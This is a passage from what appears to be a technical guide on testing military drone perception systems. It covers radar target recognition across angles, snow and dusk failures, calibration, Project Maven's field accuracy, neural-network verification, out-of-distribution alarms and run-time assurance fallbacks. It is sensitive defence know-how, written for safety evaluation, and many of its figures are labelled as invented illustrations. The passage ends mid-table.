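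Radar engineers have long separated these two kinds of test. A standard operating condition uses similar circumstances for training and testing, such as the 17 and 15 degree depression angles in the MSTAR vehicle images. An extended operating condition deliberately makes them differ. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, also tests at 30 and 45 degrees, on different versions of a vehicle, and on images with added noise.

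Recognition gets harder because the same vehicle can produce different radar images. According to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), the echo changes with the position of movable parts, the vehicle's equipment and materials, camouflage, objects in the way, and the sensor's angle and resolution. Even a small change of angle may alter which points on the vehicle reflect most strongly.

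In Shaya's averages, given earlier, accuracy falls as the gap between training and test angles widens. The separate results show that gaps of equal size can have very different effects. Each row below gives the accuracy of a network trained on images at one angle. Figures in italics are for held-out images at the training angle.

| Training angle | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
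|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | *88.0%* | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| 30° | 58.5% | *87.8%* | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | *89.2%* | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | *82.8%* |

The network's performance fell by 17 points between 45 and 30 degrees, and by 48 points between 45 and 60. A tester who measured only the first change and assumed a symmetrical decline would overestimate performance at 60 degrees by 31 points. Testers need to vary a factor in both directions wherever both can occur.

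Training on more images from the same angle may not help much at angles far from it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced this dataset, trained a network of the same family on about three times as many images, all at 15 degrees. The network scored 63.2 per cent at 30 degrees, 45.1 at 45 and 21.3 at 60. That is about 9 points higher than the first row of the table at 30 degrees, but no higher at 60. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training settings and test images.

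Tests under extended conditions also have limits. *ATRNet-STAR* collected most of its images at night, in light wind and without rain or snow. It also changed only one type of condition in each extended test, so the results don't show what happens when the angle and the scene are both new.

### Familiar values in new combinations

Two small losses don't always add up to a small loss. Suppose the invented testers measure recall for two factors, separately and then together:

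| | No snow | 25% snow |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 93% | 81% |
| Dusk | 87% | 42% |

Snow alone lowers recall by 12 percentage points and dusk alone by 6. If the losses added up, recall with both would be 93 − 12 − 6 = 75 per cent. It is 42 per cent, 33 points lower. Perhaps when snow hides the dirt tracks, the detector relies on hard shadows, which are absent at dusk. Separate curves for snow and light would not have shown this extra loss.

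Shaya's experiment with missing vehicle types, described earlier, tested a real combination of this kind. The network had seen the types and the test angle, but never together. At a gap of 15 degrees, accuracy on those types was 68.6 per cent, close to the 71.0 per cent when no type had images at the test angle. At a gap of 30 degrees, it was 28.7 per cent, compared with 41.0 per cent when no type had such images.

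In these two cases, the network scored 81 to 86 per cent on the vehicle types that had images at the test angle. A user who checked it at that angle with a common vehicle would have thought it worked well.

Testers can use the pair counts from the previous section to list the untested pairs of conditions, then start with those that will occur together on the mission. For a northern winter, snow with a low sun belongs near the top of the list, while snow with a high summer sun can wait.

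### Searching for the boundary automatically

When a test involves many factors, people can't choose every test point by hand. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook recommends software that searches simulated results for outliers and boundaries. Outliers are individual results far from the usual pattern, and boundaries are regions where a small change in conditions causes a large change in the output.

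A common outlier measure is the z-score, which is the distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (result − average) / standard deviation

If 500 simulated flights of the invented drone have an average recall of 90 per cent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, a flight with 72 per cent recall has a z-score of −6. Someone should examine that flight, because the cause might be a real weakness or a simulator error, such as a truck placed underground.

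When only one factor varies, testers can search for the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Suppose the invented testers want to know how much snow cover brings recall below 65 per cent, and they know from the flights that the answer is between 25 and 50 per cent. In the simulator they try the midpoint, 37.5 per cent, and the detector finds 77 of 100 vehicles. They then try 43.75 per cent and it finds 52, so the boundary lies between about 38 and 44 per cent. At the next midpoint, recall would probably be too close to 65 per cent for them to tell from 100 passes whether it was above or below.

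Halving is less simple with ten factors, because the boundary is then a surface. Software can instead run a few hundred scattered simulations, fit a statistical model that predicts recall from the conditions, and choose the next simulations where the prediction changes fastest or is least certain. It refits the model after each batch. The guidebook lists several tools, including the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which Ellis and colleagues also mention as a way to choose relevant tests when the number of possible situations is huge.

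This kind of search can miss a small, isolated region of failure because nearby results show no sign of it, so testers should keep part of the budget for random points. They also need a simulator that resembles reality closely enough, as the guidebook requires. The testers in the invented example can check their simulator against the five measured snow levels. If it gives a recall of 80 per cent at half cover, where the flights gave 46 per cent, the failure boundary found with it can't be trusted. If it agrees with the flights, the testers should next fly at about 40 per cent cover, where a live test will be most informative.

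### Randomising the conditions

Domain randomisation supplies the random points by using software to vary the surroundings, such as light and terrain, and the system's own properties, such as sensor noise and motor limits. Developers originally used the method to train models. The guidebook also recommends it for testing because it produces unusual scenarios that people may not think of.

Random sampling is less efficient than a boundary search at finding rare failures. If a failure occupies one thousandth of the simulated conditions, 1,000 random scenarios have a 37 per cent chance of missing it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The share of random scenarios that fail also does not predict the failure rate in the field. If testers draw snow cover evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, about half of their scenarios will have more than 50 per cent cover, however rare that is on the actual roads.

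The guidebook warns testers to set realistic ranges and avoid biased randomisation. Testers should also ask whether the developers trained the component with the generator that produced the test scenes. If so, the unusual scenes resemble its training data, and a good score is evidence mainly of how well it handles that generator's output.

### Following a fault to its consequence

A failure path is a sequence of events that starts with a fault and ends in an error or an unwanted outcome. In failure-path testing, testers deliberately cause the fault and observe what happens. The guidebook's examples include invalid inputs, slow or broken networks, full memory and software crashes. Testers can automate part of this with fuzz testing, in which a program generates many malformed or unexpected inputs.

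A frozen camera is a good first fault for the invented drone. The testers make the camera software send the same image again and again, and then follow the path:

1. The frozen image shows an empty field, so the detector correctly draws no box.
2. The planner receives no box and keeps the drone on its search pattern.
3. The drone passes over a convoy that never appears in the image.
4. The operator, who is watching a field that looks much like any other, notices nothing for four minutes.

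The detector has made no error on the image it received, so an accuracy test would never reveal the problem, but a check for identical successive images would. The testers should record whether the software logged the fault and warned the operator, and whether the drone recovered when the images resumed. They should repeat the test after each software change, because a later version can lose the fix.

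Injected faults have to resemble real ones. *ATRNet-STAR* notes that researchers usually simulate an obstructed radar view by setting part of the image to zero, but that real obstructions in its data look different. Similarly, a black rectangle doesn't reproduce the effect of a wet lens, which blurs some areas of the image and brightens others. The testers in the invented example can spray water on a spare lens and photograph a road through it.

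Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that a single drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking on vessels with only one camera. She suggested that several lenses would make a drone boat less vulnerable. Testing for such faults can therefore lead to changes in the hardware as well as the model.

The guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to list every failure path in a complex system, and that these tests can raise false alarms or miss faults with delayed effects. The hazard analysis described earlier helps testers choose which faults to inject first.

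### Recording confidence

A confidence score of 0.9 looks like a 90 per cent chance of being right, but nothing in ordinary training guarantees this, and agreement inside the envelope may disappear outside it. Testers can compare the two directly:

overconfidence = average confidence of the boxes − share of boxes that are correct

For the invented detector, overconfidence is about zero on bare ground, 25 points at half snow cover and 48 points at full cover. Its average confidence does fall, from 0.90 to 0.81, but far too little to warn anyone. (The share of correct boxes also depends on how common vehicles are, so the testers should compare both figures on the same flights.)

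An average over boxes leaves out missed vehicles, which have no box, so the testers should also save the detector's highest score at the position of each missed vehicle, even when it is below the threshold for drawing a box. If the threshold is 0.5, lowering it might recover the vehicles missed in snow if most of them scored 0.4, but not if they scored 0.02. A lower threshold would also produce more false boxes.

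A US Air Force test is the best-known military example of overconfidence. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* relates an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior officer responsible for intelligence and surveillance. An experimental program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 per cent of the time, but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", Simpson said. He blamed the training data.

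Air Force Times dates the case to 2021, so it is evidence about an older model. The later article places the 25 per cent score "in real conditions", whereas the original account describes a test with data from a second sensor. Simpson gave no number of trials, and his remark could mean an average confidence of 90 per cent or high confidence in 90 per cent of cases. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell from the account which change caused the low score. Three more tests, each changing only one of them, might have shown which one did.

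Shaya likewise describes radar networks' mistakes on missing vehicle types as "confident" identifications, but reports no confidence scores. The networks had to name one of 40 types and could not answer "unknown", so their wrong answers do not show that they were confident. Shaya proposes that software compare the radar's angle, which is always known, with the angles in the library for each candidate type and send the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This check does not depend on confidence. The next section, on run-time protections, covers other methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs during a flight.

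### Project Maven in snow

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to find objects in drone video. Early on, it performed poorly even on the missions the team first fielded it for. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time.

In the most widely repeated figures, soldiers identified tanks correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, with Maven falling to 30 per cent in snow, according to Bloomberg data relayed by the Kyiv Independent. These figures date from before 2025 and describe an earlier version of the system. They include no score for soldiers in snow, so it is unclear whether snow makes tanks harder for anyone to identify or whether the weakness was Maven's. The Kyiv Independent's report also doesn't give the number of images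 or explain how the testers counted false detections.

In interviews in 2026, Manson described other departures from the training conditions. She told The Wire China that algorithms which had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 per cent. The algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and couldn't detect when a tank had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage.

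The scores began to recover after the team collected new satellite images and had the vendors retrain their models. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes overnight retraining, but she told The Wire China that the recovery took time. Both can be true, since one training run may take a night while collecting and labelling the images takes weeks. A force that relies on retraining needs to know how long each step takes before a war starts.

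Manson gives no score for the retrained models, and the 2026 accounts give no newer measurement in snow. Her latest remarks are about other tasks. She says that accuracy at recognising ships is still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite a large effort since 2023 to collect images, and that automatic target recognition on board drones has not yet succeeded. Because she reports for Bloomberg, these accounts may share sources with the earlier figures and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. They are good evidence that moving a detector to a new region can severely reduce its accuracy, but they say little about the exact size of the loss today.

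### Equal scores and unequal failures

Two versions of a detector can have the same score inside the envelope and still behave very differently once conditions change. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found this problem in machine learning models. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, they call it underspecification because the training data and procedure don't determine a single model.

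For example, if every vehicle in the invented training images stands on a dirt track, a model that responds to tracks can have the same low error as one that responds to vehicle outlines. The random starting values may determine which model training produces, and the two behave differently only when snow covers the tracks.

The developers in this hypothetical example could test for this by training five detectors on the same images with different random starting values. Suppose each detector finds between 92 and 94 of 100 vehicles on bare ground, but at half snow cover they find 31, 40, 46, 58 and 67. A detector's performance in snow would then depend largely on its random starting values, so the testers would have to repeat the snow flights after any retraining.

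The testers can also run all five detectors on unlabelled images of snow and look for disagreements. This is a form of differential testing, one of the methods named in the Department of Defense's manual. Wherever two detectors disagree about a box, at least one is wrong, so the disagreements show people which images to examine. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all five may have learned the same mistake.

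Other research suggests that test scores are more informative. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models and found a strong correlation between accuracy inside and outside their training conditions, so models that did better inside generally did better outside. This held across different designs, amounts of data and lengths of training, and for tasks that included classifying satellite images. The correlation was weaker for some artificially corrupted photographs and for a collection of tissue images.

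The two findings are compatible. A strong correlation across many models means that a model scoring 90 per cent inside the envelope will usually beat one scoring 70 per cent when both are tested outside it. The correlation is little help in ranking two models that score 93.0 and 93.4. The loss outside the envelope can also be large despite a strong correlation, since every model could lose 50 points and keep its rank.

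The radar results in *ATRNet-STAR* suggest when the correlation holds. The paper gives the accuracy of ten model designs under standard conditions and under five kinds of change. The correlations below are calculated from those scores. A correlation of 1 means that the designs fall on a rising straight line, and 0 means no linear relation. The middle column shows ConvNeXt, which scored 96.0 per cent under standard conditions.

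| What changed between training and testing | ConvNeXt's accuracy | Correlation with standard accuracy, ten designs |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 83.1% | 0.88 |
| Radar frequency band | 88.4% | 0.82 |
| Depression angle | 43.1% | 0.80 |
| Scene, from simple to cluttered | 16.5% | 0.02 |
| Side from which the radar views the vehicle | 21.1% | −0.28 |

A programme manager could have used the standard scores to pick a good design for the first three changes, but not for a new scene. The design that scored highest under standard conditions, at 96.4 per cent, recognised 19.5 per cent of vehicles in new scenes, while one that scored 89.1 per cent recognised 33.6 per cent. The design that scored lowest under standard conditions did best when the viewing side changed.

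With only ten designs, the true correlation for scenes could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.6. The researchers also trained each design again for each kind of change, so the table compares designs, whereas Miller and colleagues followed individual trained models.

Shaya's background experiment supports the same distinction with individual networks. The background helped the networks in familiar scenes and misled them in new ones. A standard score is a reasonable guide when a change makes the useful clues fainter for every model, but it can lead to the wrong conclusion when the change makes a useful clue misleading.

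Random starting values mattered less in that experiment than in the invented one. Across three training runs, the standard deviation of accuracy on whole images rose from 0.1 points in the training scenes to 0.8 in new scenes. D'Amour and colleagues would expect the spread to grow, but it was still small compared with the overall fall in accuracy. Three runs are too few to rule out an occasional bad one.

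A change of design can matter more. Shaya found that SARATR-X and ConvNeXt scored within half a point of each other under standard conditions, but ConvNeXt scored 6 points higher in new scenes. *ATRNet-STAR*, which used different training settings, also found the two within half a point under standard conditions, but SARATR-X was 3 points ahead in new scenes. Developers can reasonably use standard scores to discard weak designs, but they have to test outside the envelope to choose between the leading ones.

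### A written statement for the invented detector

A short statement should summarize the results so that an operator or approving official can understand them without reading the test report. The following example covers snow and a frozen camera, using invented figures.

| Question | Statement for detector 1.0 |
|---|---|
| What did the testers try? | Flights over parked vehicles on farmland, in the low band, at five levels of snow cover by day and with 25 per cent cover at dusk; simulated flights by day; one bench test with a frozen camera |
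| How does it fail? | In snow it mostly misses vehicles. It also draws boxes around rocks and patches of bare ground. |
| How fast? | By day it finds 93 of 100 vehicles on bare ground, 81 with a quarter of the ground under snow, 46 with half and 22 with all of it. At dusk it finds only 42 with a quarter under snow. Heavy snowfall could take it through this range during one flight. |
| Does its confidence fall too? | Hardly. Average confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.81 while the share of correct boxes drops from 90 to 33 per cent. Nobody should use the confidence score as a warning of snow. |
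| What does the operator see? | After a miss, an ordinary picture without a box, and a drone that continues its search. False boxes rise from about 40 an hour to about 175 in full snow, so repeated circling over nothing may be the first sign of trouble. |
| What happens if the camera freezes? | The picture stops changing, but no alarm sounds. The detector keeps giving the result for the last image. |
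| What remains unknown? | Performance over snow from the high band; vehicles with snow on their roofs; woodland and falling snow; netting and other enemy action; whether a retrained detector would fail in the same way. Simulation puts the point where recall drops below 65 per cent at about 40 per cent cover, but nobody has flown there. |

The last row should name specific conditions, such as snow on vehicle roofs. From that entry, a mission planner can learn that the 22 per cent comes from vehicles with clear roofs, which may be easier to find than snow-covered ones. A general entry such as "Performance outside the envelope is unknown" would be true of any detector and would give the planner nothing to check.

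## Limiting failures with proofs, monitors and backup controllers

The developers may not be able to fix the failures listed in the invented detector's written statement before the drone flies, but they can still limit the damage. For some networks, they can prove before a flight that the output obeys a rule for every input in a given range. During a flight, software can flag unfamiliar images or take control from a learned component that is approaching a limit.

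### What a proof covers

Formal verification mathematically proves that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a bounded region, whereas testing shows only what the network does with the inputs tried.

Many networks are built from a simple unit, the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A toy network with two of them shows how a proof works:

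output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1.5 while x is between −1 and 1. A verification tool first bounds each unit. Neither can exceed 1, so the output can't exceed 2, but that bound is too loose to prove the property. The tool then splits the range of x at zero. For x from 0 to 1, the second unit gives 0, so the output is at most 1. For x from −1 to 0, the first unit gives 0, so the output is again at most 1. The two halves cover every input in the range, so the property holds.

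A network with 300 ReLUs could require up to 2³⁰⁰ such cases, a number with 91 digits. Practical tools use tighter bounds to avoid most of the splits. A tool can produce a proof, find a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or run out of time.

### The ACAS Xu experiment

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It takes the position and speed of an intruding aircraft and advises "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. An early design stored its advice in a 2-gigabyte table. Developers trained 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs, to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

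Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters can rule out a bad output between the tested points. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, therefore tried to prove ten properties of the networks. Six of them show the range of results:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. For a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value (low scores are better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
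| 2. In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4. With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| 7. With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8. With a large vertical separation, after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

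The tool proved the other four properties, each on a single network. Simulations had already suggested that one network disagreed with the original table. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed this, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours of computing.

### What tools could verify in 2026

Verification has become much faster since then. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on several kinds of network.

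| Network | Size | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 parameters | The ten properties above | 139 proved, 47 disproved, of 186 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 proved, 6 disproved, of 100 |
| Simplified object detector | Images of 52 × 52 pixels | At least one correct box remains after small pixel changes | 66 proved, of 72 |
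| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Same label if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 proved, 36 disproved, of 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 proved, of 18 |

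How hard a network is to verify depends on the operations inside it and the size of the input region, as well as on the size of the network. The tool handled the largest network in the table without difficulty but failed in 77 cases on transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters, partly because the organisers had removed the easy transformer problems.

For images, the regions are usually very small. One of the indoor classifiers' properties allows the camera to rotate by 0.00025 degrees either way. The invented drone's camera swivels through 56 degrees, so covering that movement for a single scene would take 112,000 regions of this size. Snow on the ground changes pixel values by far more than 1/255 of their range.

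Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may lose accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe one design trained to classify small photographs into ten classes. When its training allowed for pixel changes of up to 2/255, it labelled 84 per cent of test images correctly, and a verification tool could prove that the label would stay correct under such changes for 66 per cent. When training allowed for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57 and 35 per cent.

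Verification tools can also be wrong. The organisers marked 94 of one tool's answers as incorrect, 58 of another's and one of the winner's. Rounding is a particular difficulty because proofs often assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. Almost none of these has a known counterexample, so the competition can't show whether the 77 proofs that the winner didn't find are correct. A tester who relies on a proof should repeat it with a second tool that uses a different method.

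### When the property misses the hazard

The usefulness of a proof depends on how well the property being proved captures what safety requires. The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable because the property was stricter than safety required. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can score worst after a turn advisory even when the intruder is far away.

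A single counterexample also doesn't show how often a property fails. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) estimates the share of inputs that violate a property. In one ACAS Xu network, at least 2.35 per cent of the inputs in the relevant region violated property 2. The share could be different for real encounters, which may be concentrated in another part of the region.

The more dangerous mistake is to prove a property that doesn't prevent the accident. Each piece of a network's advice can be acceptable on its own, but an aircraft that follows a series of them may still collide. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that following the ACAS Xu networks' advice avoids collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters and found unsafe ones. Their finding is more worrying because they assumed perfect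 sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, and real encounters are harder than that. It applies to the early prototype networks, not to every version of ACAS Xu.

Analysis of whole encounters can also succeed: *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used it to verify two simplified systems inspired by the same family. The proofs depend on a model of how the aircraft move, so they apply to a real aircraft only as far as the model matches its motion.

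The most important property of the hypothetical detector is that it draws a box around every vehicle, but nobody can state this precisely enough to prove it, because there is no rule for what a vehicle looks like from the air. The developers can only prove that the detector's answer on a particular labelled image stays the same after small changes to that image. If the detector misses a vehicle in the original image, the proof shows that it will also miss the vehicle in the changed versions.

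### Detecting unfamiliar images

When a proof isn't possible, the drone can at least check whether an image resembles those the component was trained on. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One possible score is the distance between the network's internal representation of the new image and those of the closest training images.

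Developers can set the threshold using familiar images they held back from training. Suppose they score 2,000 such images and accept false alarms on 5 per cent of them. They sort the scores and put the threshold just below the 100th highest.

This fixes the false-alarm rate on familiar images, but doesn't establish how many unfamiliar ones the alarm will catch. The testers need images of each kind of change, with a separate score for each. In the invented case, the developers tried several scores and kept the one that worked best on snow:

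| Images | Used to choose the score? | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes, new flights | No | 5% |
| Snow-covered ground | Yes | 95% |
| Fog | No | 70% |
| Slanted view while circling | No | 30% |
| Vehicles under netting | No | 12% |

The chosen score responds to snow because snow changes the colour and brightness of nearly the whole image, whereas netting changes only a few pixels around the vehicle. The score may also depend on internal descriptions that the network learned for a different purpose. If the network learned to ignore a difference, two images that differ in that way get almost the same description, so the distance between them is small. The developers should therefore keep some kinds of change completely out of tuning, since new snow images would test only whether the alarm recognises more snow.

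An out-of-distribution detector that is a trained network needs its own training data, tests and declared envelope. Christensen and colleagues left such detectors out of their comparison for this reason. Their own method, described earlier, is easier to inspect, but it checks recorded conditions such as altitude, so it can't detect netting.

A detector can also be right about an unfamiliar image. The invented detector still finds 90 of 100 vehicles when snow covers a tenth of the ground, so an alarm in those conditions could interrupt useful work. The detector can also miss a vehicle in an ordinary image. Testers should count how many of the detector's errors the alarm catches, as well as how many unusual images it flags.

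### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm that catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar frames and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of normal ones sounds reliable. Suppose the drone records 10,000 frames and 1 per cent of them are out of distribution:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of distribution | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

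Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16 per cent, are correct. If the drone checks one frame a second, the operator gets a false alarm about every 20 seconds and will probably start ignoring the alarms. Like the detector's precision, the share of correct alarms depends on how common the event is. If half the frames had been out of distribution, 95 per cent of the alarms would have been correct.

Raising the threshold increases the share of alarms that are correct if it removes proportionally more false alarms than correct ones. If the alarm in the invented example caught 60 of the 100 unfamiliar frames at a higher threshold and wrongly flagged 10 normal ones, 86 per cent of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss 40 unfamiliar frames instead of 5.

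Another remedy is to require several flagged frames in a row. Snow usually stays in view for longer than a second, so the monitor should still detect it with little delay. If frames were independent, the probability of three false flags in a row would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But neighbouring frames are not independent, since an odd-looking barn may trigger all three, so the testers have to measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary flights.

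### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance automates part of the response to an alarm. A learned component controls the aircraft while separate software monitors a stated limit and can take over. The US Department of Defense lists run-time assurance among its recommended methods for testing autonomous systems. According to Ellis and colleagues, Assured Autonomy, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), combined proofs during design with monitoring in operation.

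A typical arrangement repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the aircraft's state and works out whether the backup could still keep it within the limit if it took over after this command.
3. If so, the switching rule passes the command on. Otherwise, it gives control to the backup controller.
4. The backup controller, which is simple enough to verify by ordinary methods, stops the aircraft or steers it away from the limit.
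5. The learned controller gets control back only when the aircraft is well inside the limit, so that the two controllers don't swap back and forth.

The safety argument then depends mainly on the monitor, the switching rule and the backup. Engineers can use a learned controller they can't fully verify, as long as those three parts work. But the monitor must cover every dangerous behaviour, including combinations of commands like those the XQ-58A's limiters would have let through.

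### Switching in time on a taxiway

Aircraft taxiing is a useful test case because the limit is easy to state. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. A controller uses these estimates to steer. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes a similar function for an uncrewed aircraft with a camera on the wing, and measures the distance from the nose wheel to the centreline. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) sets the limit at 2 m on either side of the centreline.

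The monitor needs its own measurement of position. If the aircraft is 1.9 m from the centreline and the network estimates 0.2 m, a monitor that relies on the network's estimate will do nothing. A satellite navigation receiver could supply an independent position measurement, with some error.

The monitor also has to act before the aircraft reaches 2 m, because the aircraft keeps drifting while the software reacts and the brakes work. With e for the position error, h for the heading error, v for speed, t for the reaction delay and a for the braking rate, the latest safe point to switch is:

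switching distance = 2 − e − sin(h) × (v × t + v² / 2a)

Suppose the position error is 0.3 m, the heading error is at most 3 degrees, the delay is half a second and the brakes slow the aircraft at 2 m/s². These figures are invented, apart from the 2 m limit.

| Speed | Drift during the delay | Drift while braking | Position error | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 0.26 m | 1.31 m | 0.30 m | 0.13 m |
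| 5 m/s | 0.13 m | 0.33 m | 0.30 m | 1.24 m |

At 10 m/s the backup would take over whenever the aircraft was more than 13 cm from the centreline. That might be safe, but the learned controller would hardly ever steer the aircraft. At 5 m/s there is enough room for ordinary steering errors.

The calculation also depends on assumptions made during development. If a wet taxiway halves the braking rate, the aircraft at 5 m/s has to switch at 0.91 m, so a monitor set to 1.24 m would act too late. If the learned controller can turn the aircraft by more than 3 degrees, the monitor needs a separate limit on heading. Testers should force the worst permitted combination of speed, heading and delay and check that the aircraft stays within 2 m. They should also count unnecessary switches during normal taxiing.

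Researchers have also tested run-time assurance in flight. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a study by Cofer, Amundson and colleagues of run-time assurance for learned taxiing, and a flight test by Cofer and colleagues of a collision-avoidance network protected by run-time assurance.

### When the fallback is dangerous

A taxiing aircraft can usually stop safely. Ellis and colleagues make a similar point about commercial self-driving cars, for which an unnecessary stop probably costs less than hitting a pedestrian. In war, stopping may be the most dangerous thing a vehicle can do. The invented drone has several possible fallbacks, each with its own problems:

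| Fallback | What it requires | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Circle in place | A known position and spare battery | The drone becomes an easy target and reveals what its side is watching |
| Fly home | Navigation that works under jamming, and enough battery | The enemy follows it to the launch site |
| Land | Flat, clear ground | The enemy captures the drone and its trained model |
| Hand over to the operator | A radio link and an operator who is paying attention | Jamming cuts the link, or the operator needs too long to understand the situation |
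| Continue without the detector | Someone to watch the video, live or afterwards | The drone misses a convoy in the meantime |

Handing control to an operator takes time and requires a working radio link. If the hypothetical drone flies at 20 m/s and the operator needs 10 seconds to take control, the monitor has to alert the operator while the drone is still at least 200 m from the limit. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the alert will not arrive, so the drone also needs a fallback that works without the radio.

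Fallbacks can also fail for the same reason as the component they replace. A drone that flies home because its satellite navigation looks wrong can't rely on satellite navigation to get there. An enemy may also exploit the fallback. Once it notices that jamming sends the drones home, it can keep them away from a road with a cheap jammer.

No single fallback is therefore right for a whole mission. Developers could choose one for each phase of the flight and each kind of fault. For example, an aircraft could land if it is near the launch site, but fly home by a planned route if it is further away. Mission planners should check these choices before each flight, since a field that was safe to land in last week may now be held by the enemy.

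The response should also depend on how reliable the alarm is. With 495 false alarms in 10,000 frames, a drone that flew home at every alarm would rarely finish a mission. An alarm this unreliable can justify a warning on the operator's screen or a second pass from another angle. Only a check that seldom gives false alarms, such as one that compares altitude with a minimum, should turn the aircraft around without human approval.

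### Misidentified targets

Run-time assurance works best for physical limits, because separate instruments can measure them. An altimeter gives the drone's height even when the detector is wrong about the vehicle below. If a navigation unit shows that the drone is about to leave its permitted area, simple software can turn it back.

A monitor may have no separate measurement of an object's identity to compare with the detector's label. If the detector labels a tractor as an armoured vehicle, a second detector trained on the same images may make the same mistake.

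Simple checks can catch some implausible labels. Suppose each pixel in the invented drone's image covers 5 cm of ground and the detector draws a box 30 pixels long. The object is 1.5 m long, too short for a truck, so a size rule could reject this hay bale. A thermal camera might show whether an engine is warm, though a parked truck may be cold. A tractor of plausible size with a warm engine could pass both checks, and neither check can find a vehicle the detector missed, because there is no box to check.

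The operator may be the only other check, but an operator looking at the same blurred image isn't fully independent of the detector. For an armed system, the monitor could confine the weapon to a stated area and period. That would limit where and when a misidentified target could be attacked, but the system could still attack the wrong vehicle while obeying every limit the monitor checks.

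## Testing the component inside the whole system

On the finished drone, the hypothetical detector shares a processor, a battery and a radio with other equipment. It is also one step in a process that ends with a person looking at a screen. A detector that did well on stored images can fail on the drone even though it hasn't been retrained.

### What changes at installation

Developers usually train a model on large computers that store each parameter with 32 bits. To fit the model on a small aircraft, they may compress each parameter to 8 bits, which allows only 256 different values. If those values run from −2.56 to 2.54 in steps of 0.02, a parameter of 0.374 becomes 0.38 and one of 0.009 becomes zero. Most of the detector's boxes will stay the same, but a faint vehicle that scored 0.52 before compression might now score 0.49, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer draw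 a box around it.

The testers can measure the damage by running both versions on the same images. Suppose the images contain 400 vehicles:

| | Compressed version finds it | Compressed version misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Original finds it | 352 | 16 |
| Original misses it | 4 | 28 |

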